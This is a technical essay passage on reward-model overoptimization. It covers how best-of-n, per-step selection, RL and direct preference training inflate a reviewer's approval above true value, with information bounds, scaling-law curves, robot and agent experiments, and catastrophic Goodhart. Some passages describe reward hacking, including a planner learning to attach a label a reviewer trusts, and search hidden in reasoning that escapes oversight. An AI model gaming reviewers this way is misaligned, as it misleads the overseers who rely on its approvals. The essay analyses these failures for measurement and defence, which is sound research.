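Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, worked out how much such information can distort scientists' findings. A researcher who compares 2,000 genes and reports the one most closely linked to weight loss will usually overstate the link, because the search favours genes whose link looks stronger by chance in that dataset. A planner does something similar when it learns about a reviewer and then chooses a plan to suit them.

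Their measure is *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one thing tells us about another. Here it is how much the errors in the reviewer's scores tell us about which plan the planner chooses. If we call it I, measured in nats, and the errors have a typical size of σ and no heavy tails, then:

average overstatement of the chosen plan ≤ σ × √(2I)

The proof uses KL divergence to limit how much a plan's expected error rises once we know the planner chose it. Raising the average of a bell-shaped error by Δ takes at least Δ²/(2σ²) nats of KL divergence. The mutual information I is at least the average of these amounts over the plans the planner might choose, so if the mutual information is small, the rise must be small too.

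If a planner picks the best of 64 equally good plans using their scores, I is log 64, or 4.16 nats. The bound is then 2.9σ, and the true overstatement for bell-shaped errors is about 2.3σ.

If the planner sees only a yes or no after each submission, each answer carries at most one bit, or 0.69 nats. Russo and Zou show that this information adds up over rounds, even when each question depends on earlier answers. Ten answers therefore give at most 6.9 nats, as much as picking the best of 1,024 scored plans. Twenty answers are comparable to picking the best of a million, because each can halve the remaining possibilities, yet a log of 20 submissions would look like a light search.

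These are upper limits, and real feedback may reveal far less. A predictable answer carries little information. The bound counts only information about the reviewer's errors, so a message telling the planner that a warehouse has moved adds nothing to it, however long the message is. The bound is also smaller when one plan is clearly the best, because the planner would choose that plan whatever the errors were.

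Russo and Zou describe setting an information budget in advance and stopping when the rounds have used it up. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) reviews results based on the same idea, that revealing less in early stages limits the bias in later ones. The budget lasts longer if the reviewer adds random noise to their answers. If the noise has ten times the variance of the reviewer's errors, a numerical score reveals 0.05 nats, so about 14 such scores reveal as much as one clear yes or no. Without noise, the error can grow with the square root of the number of rounds, but suitable noise limits this growth to at most the fourth root, so 10,000 rounds would multiply the error by about 10 instead of 100. The drawback is that an honest planner also learns less about how to improve its plan.

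Applying Russo and Zou's bound to plan review raises two difficulties. The "true value" in the bound is the average over many fresh datasets, which for us means the average score over many fresh reviewers, so a blind spot that every reviewer shares, such as a route missing from the summary, doesn't count as an error. The bound also assumes that errors don't have heavy tails. *Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements* (2016) extends it to heavier tails and argues that other measures should replace mutual information there.

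#### What one bit can unlock

Observing one bit of information can improve a planner's ability to steer the outcome by more than one bit. Suppose a computer carries out any instructions, up to a million bits long, that come with the right 50-bit password. A planner that has to guess the password will almost always fail, so its instructions convey only about a billionth of a bit on average. Learning those 50 bits lets the planner control all million bits of the instructions.

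Even one bit can double the planner's control. If an office discards every plan filed under the wrong one of two codes, a planner that doesn't know the right code loses half its plans. Once it is told which code is right, it loses no more plans for that reason.

Russo and Zou's bound still holds, because it limits how far the score overstates the chosen plan on average, not what the planner can do with what it has learned. If a reviewer approves anything marked "checked by the safety team", the planner can discover this from one answer and put the label on every later plan. A count of leaked bits would treat that answer the same as one about the colour of the trucks, provided both were equally hard to predict and both reflected the reviewer's errors.

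*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) reports an experiment on revision in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly revised essays using feedback from an AI judge, and human experts rated the essays separately. The researchers hypothesized that the judge's scores would keep rising while the quality stalled or fell. They saw less of this with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, so a more capable model may help, at least when the same kind of model writes and judges.

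### Selection at every step

Some planners choose among options at each stage of a plan instead of comparing whole plans. They often do this with a *process reward model*, which scores each step as the planner writes it. *ETS* (2025), a paper on efficient search, notes that in areas such as maths these models have proved more reliable than models that score only the final answer.

When a planner selects at each step of a plan, the KL divergences of the steps add and the density ratios multiply. Suppose a delivery plan has ten steps, and at each one the planner writes four options and keeps the one that scores highest. Best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.64 nats, so ten steps come to 6.4 nats. Selection can make an option up to four times as likely at any one step, so a plan made entirely of rare, top-scoring options can become up to 4¹⁰ (just over a million) times as likely.

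| Search | Options written | KL divergence (nats) | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 at each of ten steps | 40 steps | 6.4 | 1,048,576 |
| Best of 40 whole plans | 40 plans | 2.7 | 40 |
| Best of 1,575 whole plans | 1,575 plans | 6.4 | 1,575 |

The top and bottom rows have the same KL divergence, but the largest density ratio is more than 600 times greater when the planner selects at every step. Selecting at every step also requires the planner to write only as much text as four whole plans.

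How much this matters depends on how the harm arises. If it comes from a single step, such as the choice of route, best-of-4 at that step can make it at most four times as likely, and best-of-4 at the other nine steps adds nothing. But suppose the harm needs a particular choice at all ten steps, and each choice has a probability of one in four and gets the top score, though it looks harmless by itself. Without selection, the planner would make all ten choices in about one plan in a million. Best-of-4 raises the probability of each choice from 25% to 68%, so the planner would make all ten in about 2% of plans (0.68 to the tenth power), or one in 45. Choosing the best of 40 whole plans would produce the same harm only about 40 times in a million.

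A company that records the options at each step can calculate both totals. If it records only "best of four", it will miss nearly all of the selection. What counts as a step may also be unclear, since a planner could select among sentences or even words. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) mentions a version that applies best-of-n to successive blocks of text.

### Training against the reviewer

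Training can build the search into the planner, which may then submit its only draft and leave the company with no candidates to count.

If the developer kept a copy of the model from before training, it can still calculate the KL divergence. It samples plans from the trained model, computes each plan's probability under both models, and averages the logarithm of the trained model's probability divided by the original's. The result is hard to compare with a count of drafts.

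Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning takes more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, and more to reach the point where further optimization does harm. They suggest that this is because best-of-n stays close to the original model, while each step of reinforcement learning builds on the previous one. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

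For repeated rounds of training with fresh human feedback, Gao and colleagues assume that the square roots of the KL divergences add, so two rounds of 4 nats come to 16 nats, not 8. The reason is that successive rounds push in the same direction. Moving a bell-shaped distribution by a distance Δ takes a KL divergence proportional to Δ², so two equal moves in one direction take four times as much as one. When a planner selects at different steps of a plan, each choice affects a different part of it, and the KL divergences themselves add. Gao and colleagues present their assumption as a simplification, so a developer should measure the total KL divergence from the original model instead of relying on either rule.

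In theory, reinforcement learning with a limit on KL divergence can reach the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence, and *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n approaches this ideal solution. In practice, training also changes things that don't affect the score. If a planner used to open its plans in 16 equally likely ways and now always uses the same one, that alone adds 2.8 nats of KL divergence, even if the reviewer doesn't care how a plan begins.

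Conversely, Gao and colleagues point out that a very small but well-aimed change could alter a model's behaviour a great deal with little KL divergence. Suppose training completely changes the planner's behaviour on one request in a thousand, with a KL divergence of 10 nats on each of those requests, and leaves the rest unchanged. The average over all requests is only 0.01 nats. This is another reason for their advice not to compare methods by KL divergence.

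They suggest the proxy score, which corresponds to approval, as another possible measure. When they plotted the gold reward against it, the two methods looked much more alike, though not identical. Reinforcement learning at first had a wider gap between the proxy and the gold reward, but later peaked at a higher gold reward.

For plan review, the approval score is a convenient measure because the company already has it. It needs no access to the model and works however the planner found the plan. But the company would have to measure the gain over some baseline, since a skilled planner may score well without any selection for approval. Scores from different reviewers also can't be compared directly, and if a reviewer gives full marks to every decent plan, the score can't show whether the search continued past that point. Nor does a higher score always mean a better response. *Checking the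 Checkers* (2026) reports a case in which 43% of the gain from training against a process reward model disappeared when the responses were merely rephrased.

### Search that leaves no drafts

Many current models reason at length before they answer. A planner might consider 30 routes in its reasoning, reject those the reviewer would question, and submit one plan, so the log shows a single draft. If we take the planner's normal output as the reference distribution, the KL divergence is zero, because the reference distribution already includes all of the selection.

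The search can also happen inside a product. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the "Pro" versions of chat models often use techniques related to best-of-n. A customer who asks for one plan may receive one selected from many candidates, with no way to tell how many there were.

If the company can read the planner's reasoning, it can start by counting the options that appear there. This will miss any that the model weighed without writing them down, and a single line such as "avoid anything through the city centre" can rule out a thousand routes. The length of the reasoning is easier to measure, but hard to convert into bits. The post *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* describes a case where the conversion is simple. If plans combine several components, the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of components. When a plan's benefit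 is proportional to its number of components, and good plans are about as common at every size, the gain grows only with the logarithm of the time spent searching, much as it does for best-of-n. Those are strong assumptions, and a planner that reuses what it has already worked out might do better.

KL divergence is also hard to calculate here because many chains of reasoning can lead to the same plan, and the plan's probability is the sum over all of them, which nobody can compute in full. A developer can instead calculate the KL divergence for the reasoning and the plan together. By the data processing inequality, this is an upper bound on the KL divergence for the plan alone, but it may be far too high because it includes every change in the model's written reasoning.

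Bits of optimization are more practical because they need only a baseline and a score. The company could draw 1,000 plans from an earlier version of the planner, or from the same planner with its reasoning switched off, and count how many score at least as well as the submitted plan. If one does, the plan represents about 10 bits, whether the search took place in drafts, in training or in the reasoning. A baseline of 1,000 plans can't measure much more than that, and the result doesn't distinguish better planning from better guessing about the reviewer. To separate the two, the company could compare the plans the planner writes with and without information about who will review them. This comparison would still miss anything the planner had already learned about the reviewer in training.

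How much a planner gains from further drafts may be indirect evidence of earlier selection. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) addresses a known side effect of reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, that it makes best-of-n less effective for large n. This could be because training concentrates the model on a narrower range of answers, so new drafts offer fewer real alternatives. If so, when a planner gains little approval from 64 drafts, much of the selection may have happened during training, before the company asked for a plan. The planner's plans may also be much alike for some other reason, and the approval scores alone can't distinguish these cases.

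## How does overoptimization grow as selection increases?

Once researchers can measure how strongly a search selects, they can plot true value against selection. Gao and colleagues drew the first careful curves of this kind in 2022 and found that true value rose and then fell as selection increased. Later researchers have found the same pattern in other kinds of training and search. In some recent experiments with AI agents, the pattern is weak or absent, usually where the reviewer was good or the search was light.

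### The founding experiment

The gold reward model, which stood in for true value, had 6 billion parameters (the numbers a neural network adjusts as it learns). It scored 100,000 pairs of responses to ordinary written requests, and the researchers labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as better. They trained proxy reward models on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers left out two even smaller proxies that did hardly better than chance.

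They then searched against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. They set the average gold reward before selection to 0 and measured gains in standard deviations, so a gain of 1 means the selected responses were on average one standard deviation better than unselected ones.

The researchers drew their curves against the square root of the KL divergence, which behaves like a distance and which they call d. Two formulas fitted the gold reward:

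best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α and β are constants the researchers estimated from the data. For best-of-n, α is the curve's initial slope and β determines how quickly it bends downwards.

Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fitted, which would normally be a reason for doubt. But they chose the best-of-n formula using results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it predicted the new results well when they extended the search to n = 60,000, or 10 nats. They didn't test the reinforcement-learning formula this way. It also can't be right for very light training, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

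The proxy score was harder to predict. It grew roughly in proportion to d, but none of the formulas the researchers tried fitted it well.

These curves are averages over many requests, and the curve for a single request can look quite different. One request was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, and its gold reward of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. Most people would probably prefer the sponge, so even the gold reward is an imperfect guide to true value.

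### Where the curves peak

At the top of a curve the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the gold reward is αd − βd², and its slope is α − 2βd. The peak is therefore at:

d = α / 2β

The gold reward at the peak is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives the maximum score as α/2β, but that is the value of d at the peak.) The gain falls to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance to the peak and so takes four times the KL divergence.

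For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero at:

d = exp(α/β − 1)

The gold reward at this peak is β times d. The gain falls to zero when d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak, which corresponds to about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

Suppose that best-of-n follows the first formula for our logistics planner, with made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2. The gain peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 drafts. It falls back to zero at 25 nats.

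| Drafts (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1 million | 12.8 | 3.58 | 1.02 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0 |

With these numbers, the company gets more than 90% of the largest possible gain from 64 drafts. If it wrote 60,000 drafts instead, its plans would have higher approval scores but about the same true value.

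The number of drafts at the peak is very sensitive to β. If β were 0.24 instead of 0.2, the peak would come at about 210 drafts, and if it were 0.16, at about 47,000. A company that estimated β to within 20% would still have little idea how many drafts were best. But the curve is flat near the top, so a mistake doesn't matter much on average. If β were really 0.24 and the company used 1,400 drafts, its gain would be 1.00 instead of the maximum of 1.04.

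However, the average true value might barely change even if a rare disaster became much more likely. If search made the tanker plan a thousand times as likely, for example, it would still be only one in a thousand approved plans.

The coefficients for one method don't carry over to the other. Under the reinforcement-learning formula with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain would peak at about 3,000 nats. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it would peak at 1.36 at 7.4 nats and fall to zero at about 55 nats.

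### What moves the peak

Gao and colleagues found that with larger proxies, the gold reward reached a higher peak and took more search to start falling. For best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit every proxy, and only β changed. They could therefore predict the peak gold reward for a proxy of a given size.

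They attribute most of the fall to extremal failure. A proxy may learn that longer answers are better, for example, because that was true of the answers in its training data. The search then finds answers so long that extra length no longer helps. (Whether value falls at all also depends on how often very large errors occur.)

More training data helped too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold reward substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't improve it. There was also weak evidence that proxies that predict new comparisons equally well are equally robust to search, whether their accuracy comes from size or from data.

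The planner's size mattered less than the researchers expected. They compared a language model of 6 billion parameters with one of 1.2 billion. The larger model wrote better responses before selection and gained less from it, but it did not exploit the proxy sooner. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both models, with nearly the same gap between proxy score and gold reward.

If this held generally, a company could upgrade its planner without changing its selection budget. But two model sizes are weak evidence, and Iyengar found that a stronger model's wrong programs passed the tests more often, which suggests the opposite. The curves also leave out adversarial failure, which a more capable planner might introduce.

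Developers often add a penalty for KL divergence during reinforcement learning to keep the model close to where it started. In this experiment, the penalty had about the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. For a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold reward, so the proxy score overstated the gold reward by more. The researchers caution that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

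They also used their formula to estimate the effect of training in several rounds, with a new reward model built from fresh feedback before each one. If the distances d add across rounds and the constants stay the same, splitting the training into k equal rounds adds β × d × log k to the final gold reward. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, four rounds would raise the gain at 7.4 nats from 1.4 to 3.2. This estimate looks optimistic, and the researchers left it to others to test. They expect the formula to fail if the rounds are too short.

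### How much search the feedback can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a neat rule for how the amount of data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They start from a simplified model in which there is a large collection of possible responses, whose true values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given request with probability p. The planner learns about the true values only from M comparisons between pairs of responses, and it has a KL budget of K nats. They prove that:

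average gain in true value ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Each term in the minimum comes from a separate argument. The first argument, which Russo and Zou used, implies that K nats can raise the average by at most σ√(2K).

The second argument counts responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of these are relevant to the request. The comparisons reveal nothing about the other responses, so the planner can expect only average value from those. At best, it can choose the best of about 2pM responses. The best of m draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. (The extra 1 in the formula covers requests for which none of the compared responses is relevant.)

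If the logistics company has 300,000 comparisons and p is 1%, the data term is log 6,001, or 8.7 nats, and the average gain can't exceed 4.2σ, no matter how hard the planner searches. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the data term to 9.4 nats and the limit to 4.3σ.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimization. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is about log n − 1, so under this rule the number of drafts should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. In the example, the budget would allow about 16,000 drafts, and twice as many after the company doubled its data.

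The advice is more useful for adjusting a budget than for setting the initial one, because nobody knows p for a real planner. The researchers describe p as a stylized measure of how well comparisons for one request carry over to another.

The theorem shows that searching beyond the limit can't increase the average gain, but not that it does harm. To prove that a planner can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy, which gives each response its expected true value given the comparisons. Searching harder against this proxy never lowers the expected true value, so any fall must come from the errors of real reward models, which the theorem doesn't describe.

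#### The test with a 70B gold model

The researchers tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained proxies of each size on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each trained proxy, they took 128 new requests, with 8,192 responses to each, and tried values of n up to 8,192, or about 8 nats. They recorded the highest average gold reward the search reached.

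This peak followed a straight line when the researchers plotted it against √(log M). The R², the share of the variation the line accounts for, was between 0.95 and 0.99 in all ten settings. Some settings used best-of-n, and others used an idealized version of reinforcement learning that reweights the same 8,192 responses. In some, the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels. The rule held even though the gold rewards for individual requests were somewhat skewed and so didn't quite fit the normal distribution the theorem assumes.

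| Quantity plotted against peak reward | R² for the 0.6-billion proxy, exact labels, best-of-n |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

For the smallest proxy, log M fits almost as well as √(log M), and very slightly better with noisy labels. The two functions are nearly linear in each other over this range of M, so they are hard to distinguish with only ten points. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fit better than log M with exact labels. The safest reading is that the peak grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, much more slowly than √M.

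The fits describe the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so the advice about the budget still rests mainly on the theory. The researchers increased M by adding new requests, with 300 comparisons for each, so the benefit may come partly from the variety of requests. They leave tests with human preferences and with actual training of the planner to future work.

### Training on preferences directly

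Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that overoptimization still occurs with this method, even though there is no separate score to exploit.

Researchers trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used three methods of direct training (DPO, IPO and SLiC), each with seven settings for how far the model could move from its starting point. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the KL divergence grew, the models' win rate generally rose and then fell. The models with the loosest limits often reached their best performance within the first quarter of a single pass through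 the training data.

The reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, did about as well, so the experiment supports a hump-shaped curve but doesn't show which formula is right.

The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization. This is probably because direct training uses a single network both to plan and to model people's preferences, so a larger planner also has a better model of those preferences. That would explain why planner size mattered here but not in the earlier finding, where a larger planner peaked at the same KL divergence as a smaller one.

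Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the comparisons constrain what the model does with responses that nobody compared. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the data contain two judgements, one preferring the first response to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. A model that gives the first two responses a probability of one half each fits the data perfectly well, but so does a model that always gives the third, which nobody has judged.

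Training statistics were also a poor guide to the peak, so a developer watching only those figures would have little idea when to stop. Among models of the same size, those that predicted people's preferences more accurately didn't write noticeably better summaries.

### When the right answer is known

Researchers can check the answers to maths problems directly, so they don't need a gold model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a 3-billion-parameter language model write up to 512 solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and used a reward model to choose between them. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 solutions per problem.

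They then added a penalty for unusual responses. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical responses. Its predictions are worse for responses unlike those it trained on, so its error measures how unusual a response is. The selection score becomes:

selection score = reward model's score − λ × prediction error

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers also tried ignoring the reward model's score and simply choosing the least unusual response. The table gives the peak accuracy followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

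| Problems | Reward model only | Reward model with penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty reduced the fall in accuracy from almost 8 points to 1.5. Yu and colleagues say that accuracy then improves steadily with n, but their figures still include this small decline.

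The small network had trained only on GSM8K problems, but the penalty also helped on the other two sets. On both, choosing the least unusual response worked better than any method that used the reward model. The reward model did so badly on BigBench-Hard that hard search against it removed nearly all the correct answers. Best-of-512 has a KL divergence of only 5.2 nats, which is less than the peak in our made-up logistics example. A company therefore can't assume that a number of nats that was safe in somebody else's experiment will be safe for its own system.

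Part of the improvement probably comes from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, although it didn't follow the required format. The penalty moved it down to 996th. For plan review, the method might help when flawed plans look odd, but a plan whose summary omits its harm could look ordinary.

### Weak and strong reviewers

The gap between approval and value depends heavily on the reviewer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two AI reviewers on medical and science questions. The weak one agreed with the majority of a reference panel on 76–82% of judgements, and the strong one on 92%. When a model trained against the weak reviewer, its reward from that reviewer rose sharply, while its reward from the panel rose much less and then levelled off. With the strong reviewer, the two rewards rose closely together.

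A company that sees only the approval scores may not be able to tell which of these cases it is in. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports small simulated experiments in which a flawed checker accepted more and more answers while the share of correct answers eventually fell. The same training record was compatible with several different histories of correctness, because only separate audits could distinguish correct answers from wrong ones that the checker had accepted.

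### Agents and multi-step plans

All the experiments so far selected single responses or trained models to write them. Long agent tasks offer many more opportunities for selection, and light selection often helps. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), a checker with only 4 billion parameters chose among several complete attempts at each task, which raised success to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81.8% with single attempts.

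Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, selected at every step instead. One model proposed four or eight possible actions on each turn, and a second, more capable model picked one to carry out. They tested two models as the proposer on 89 command-line tasks:

| Proposer | No selection | Best of 4 per turn | Best of 8 per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
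| K2-Horizon | 73.3% | 77.9% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.6 | 47.5% | 52.8% | 55.2% |

Bhandari and colleagues checked that the improvement didn't come from cheating. The agents also finished in 40–50% fewer turns, partly because the second model rejected steps that made no progress. The slight drop for K2-Horizon between four and eight options could easily be due to chance.

This is a lot of selection as measured by KL divergence. Best-of-4 has a KL divergence of up to 0.64 nats per turn, and the agents took about 41 turns, for a total of up to 26 nats. With eight options per turn, the total could exceed 40 nats, four times as much as in the best-of-60,000 experiment. If a nat of selection had the same effect in every setting, we would expect these agents to do badly. They probably did well because the selecting model was better at the tasks than the proposer, and because the agents could often correct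 a poor choice on the next turn.

The clearest evidence of harm from selecting at every step comes from a study of a simulated robot arm. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the arm move household objects near obstacles and human hands. Before each short burst of movement, the robot's model proposed up to 75 options, and a simulator predicted each one's outcome and scored it for progress and safety. The researchers deliberately put errors into this simulator and used an accurate one to check the selected movements.

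Averaged over all 60 tasks, more selection still helped. Going from one option to 75 with the flawed simulator raised the share of attempts that finished safely from 43.8% to 47.0% and lowered the share with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate simulator, the figures at 75 options were 49.8% and 4.5%. The simulator's errors therefore eliminated about half of the gain in safe completion and most of the reduction in safety violations.

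In some groups of tasks, safe completion did rise and then fall as the number of options grew. In the hardest tasks involving people, with a simulated arm that responded too strongly, it fell from 82% with 30 options to 70% with 75. Khattar and colleagues picked out such groups after seeing the results, but this fall remained when they ran more repetitions. The simulator's own scores also fell over the same range, so this isn't a clean case of overoptimization.

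With 75 options, the robot often did better when it didn't always take the highest-scoring one. For the arm that responded too strongly, picking at random with a preference for high scores raised safe completion across all tasks from 47.8% to 52.2%.

Khattar and colleagues also describe a study by Bakshi and Bose (2026), who had planners search against rewards learned from human preferences. The search reduced the true return by up to 76%, and best-of-n could do worse than taking a single action without selection.

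For plan review, the most worrying result from the robots is the rise in unsafe movements that the simulator had predicted to be safe. As the number of options grew to 75, these movements rose from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm responded too weakly, and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly. A filter that relied on the simulator's predictions would have missed all of them. These counts cover 40 of the 60 tasks. Across all 60, the share of attempts with a violation fell slightly, so the search seems to have removed dangers that the simulator could detect while adding ones that it couldn't.

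## Why does true value sometimes level off, sometimes fall and sometimes collapse?

The effect of harder search on true value depends mainly on the reviewer's mistakes. If large mistakes are rare enough, and no more likely for bad plans than for good ones, harder search keeps finding better plans. If very large mistakes are more common, the search mostly finds plans the reviewer has overrated, and these are no better than average. If the reviewer makes its largest mistakes about bad plans, the selected plans can be worse than plans picked at random.

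### Value plus error

Regressional failure rests on a simple model:

approval score = true value + error

If true value and error are again independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_V and σ_E, the winner of best-of-n scores on average e_n standard deviations above the mean, where e_n is the average highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. This gain divides in proportion to the variances, so:

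average gain in true value = e_n × σ_V² / √(σ_V² + σ_E²)

If the standard deviation of the errors is twice that of the true values (σ_V = 1 and σ_E = 2), a fifth of any gain in score is a gain in true value.

| Drafts (n) | Gain in score | Gain in true value | Gain with a perfect reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 1 million | 10.9 | 2.2 | 4.9 |

With this very noisy reviewer, going from 64 drafts to a million only about doubles the gain in true value. A company might reasonably say its plans had stopped improving, although their true value doesn't fall.

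The model therefore can't explain the humped curves that Gao and colleagues found. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that under best-of-n, average true value can fall only if plans somewhere in the approval ranking are worse on average than some ranked below them. For average true value to fall after many drafts, this has to happen near the very top of the ranking.

One way this could happen is extremal failure, in which the reviewer makes larger errors on plans outside the reviewer's experience. A search through a million drafts may find a delivery plan so cheap that the reviewer has never seen anything like it.

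### What an extreme score reveals

Even when errors are independent of value, the true value of high-scoring plans depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose half of all plans are good, with a true value of 1, and half are poor, with a true value of 0. To reach the same score, a poor plan needs an error one point larger than a good plan does. A high score is strong evidence of a good plan only if the larger error is much less likely than the smaller one.

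The table gives the probability that a plan is good, given its score, for three distributions of error. The normal distribution has a standard deviation of 1. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and longer tails, and here large errors become about 2.7 times rarer with each extra point of error. Student's t distribution, here with three degrees of freedom, produces very large errors far more often than the other two.

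| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

With normal errors, each extra point in a plan's score is harder to explain by luck than the one before, so a higher score is always stronger evidence of true value. With Laplace errors, each extra point is equally hard to explain by luck, and the evidence stops getting stronger. With Student's t errors, an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of the plan's true value.

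Gui and colleagues prove that the same three outcomes occur whenever true values lie within fixed limits and errors are independent of them. As n grows, the winner's true value approaches the highest possible value with normal errors and a plateau somewhere above the average with Laplace errors. With heavy-tailed errors such as Student's t, it returns to the average of unselected plans. (A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function.)

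In simulations with up to 512 candidates, true value rose and then fell in all 24 settings where the errors followed a t distribution with six or fewer degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually return to the average. A company whose planner had errors like these would get no warning of that fall from tests with up to 512 drafts. In general, the top 0.1% of the approval ranking has little effect on which drafts win until the planner writes about 1,000 of them.

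### Catastrophic Goodhart

Developers who use a KL penalty hope it will keep the planner where the approval score is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether it can. In the paper's setup, a developer trains the planner to maximize its average score minus β times its KL divergence, so a smaller β allows more selection.

Errors are light-tailed if they become rare at least exponentially fast as they get larger. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value is also light-tailed but has no upper limit, lowering β towards zero raises the average true value without limit.

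With heavy-tailed errors, a planner can get as much approval as it likes with almost no KL divergence. We can construct such a planner in three steps:

1. Choose a very high score, t.
2. Make plans that score above t more likely, until they have a total probability of 100/t, and keep their relative probabilities the same.
3. Make all other plans slightly less likely, by the same factor, to compensate.

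Suppose scores above t have a probability of 1/t³ in the reference distribution. If t is 10,000, only one plan in a trillion scores that high. The new planner writes such plans 1% of the time, which adds at least 100 points to its average score. The KL divergence is about 0.01 × log(0.01 ÷ 10⁻¹²), or 0.2 nats. If we raise t to a million, the new planner writes such plans only 0.01% of the time. Its average score still rises by at least 100 points, but the KL divergence falls to about 0.003 nats. Raising t further brings the KL divergence as close to zero as we like.

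This works only because the tail is heavy. If the probability of a score above t were e^(−t), the same gain would take about 100 nats, however high we set t. For a standard normal distribution and t = 10,000, it would take about 500,000 nats.

At a million, the new planner behaves like the original 99.99% of the time. Its approval score is excellent and its KL divergence is near zero, but as long as true value is light-tailed, average true value hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization gains nothing. It doesn't imply that the plans are dangerous, though a plan with an enormous error in its score could be.

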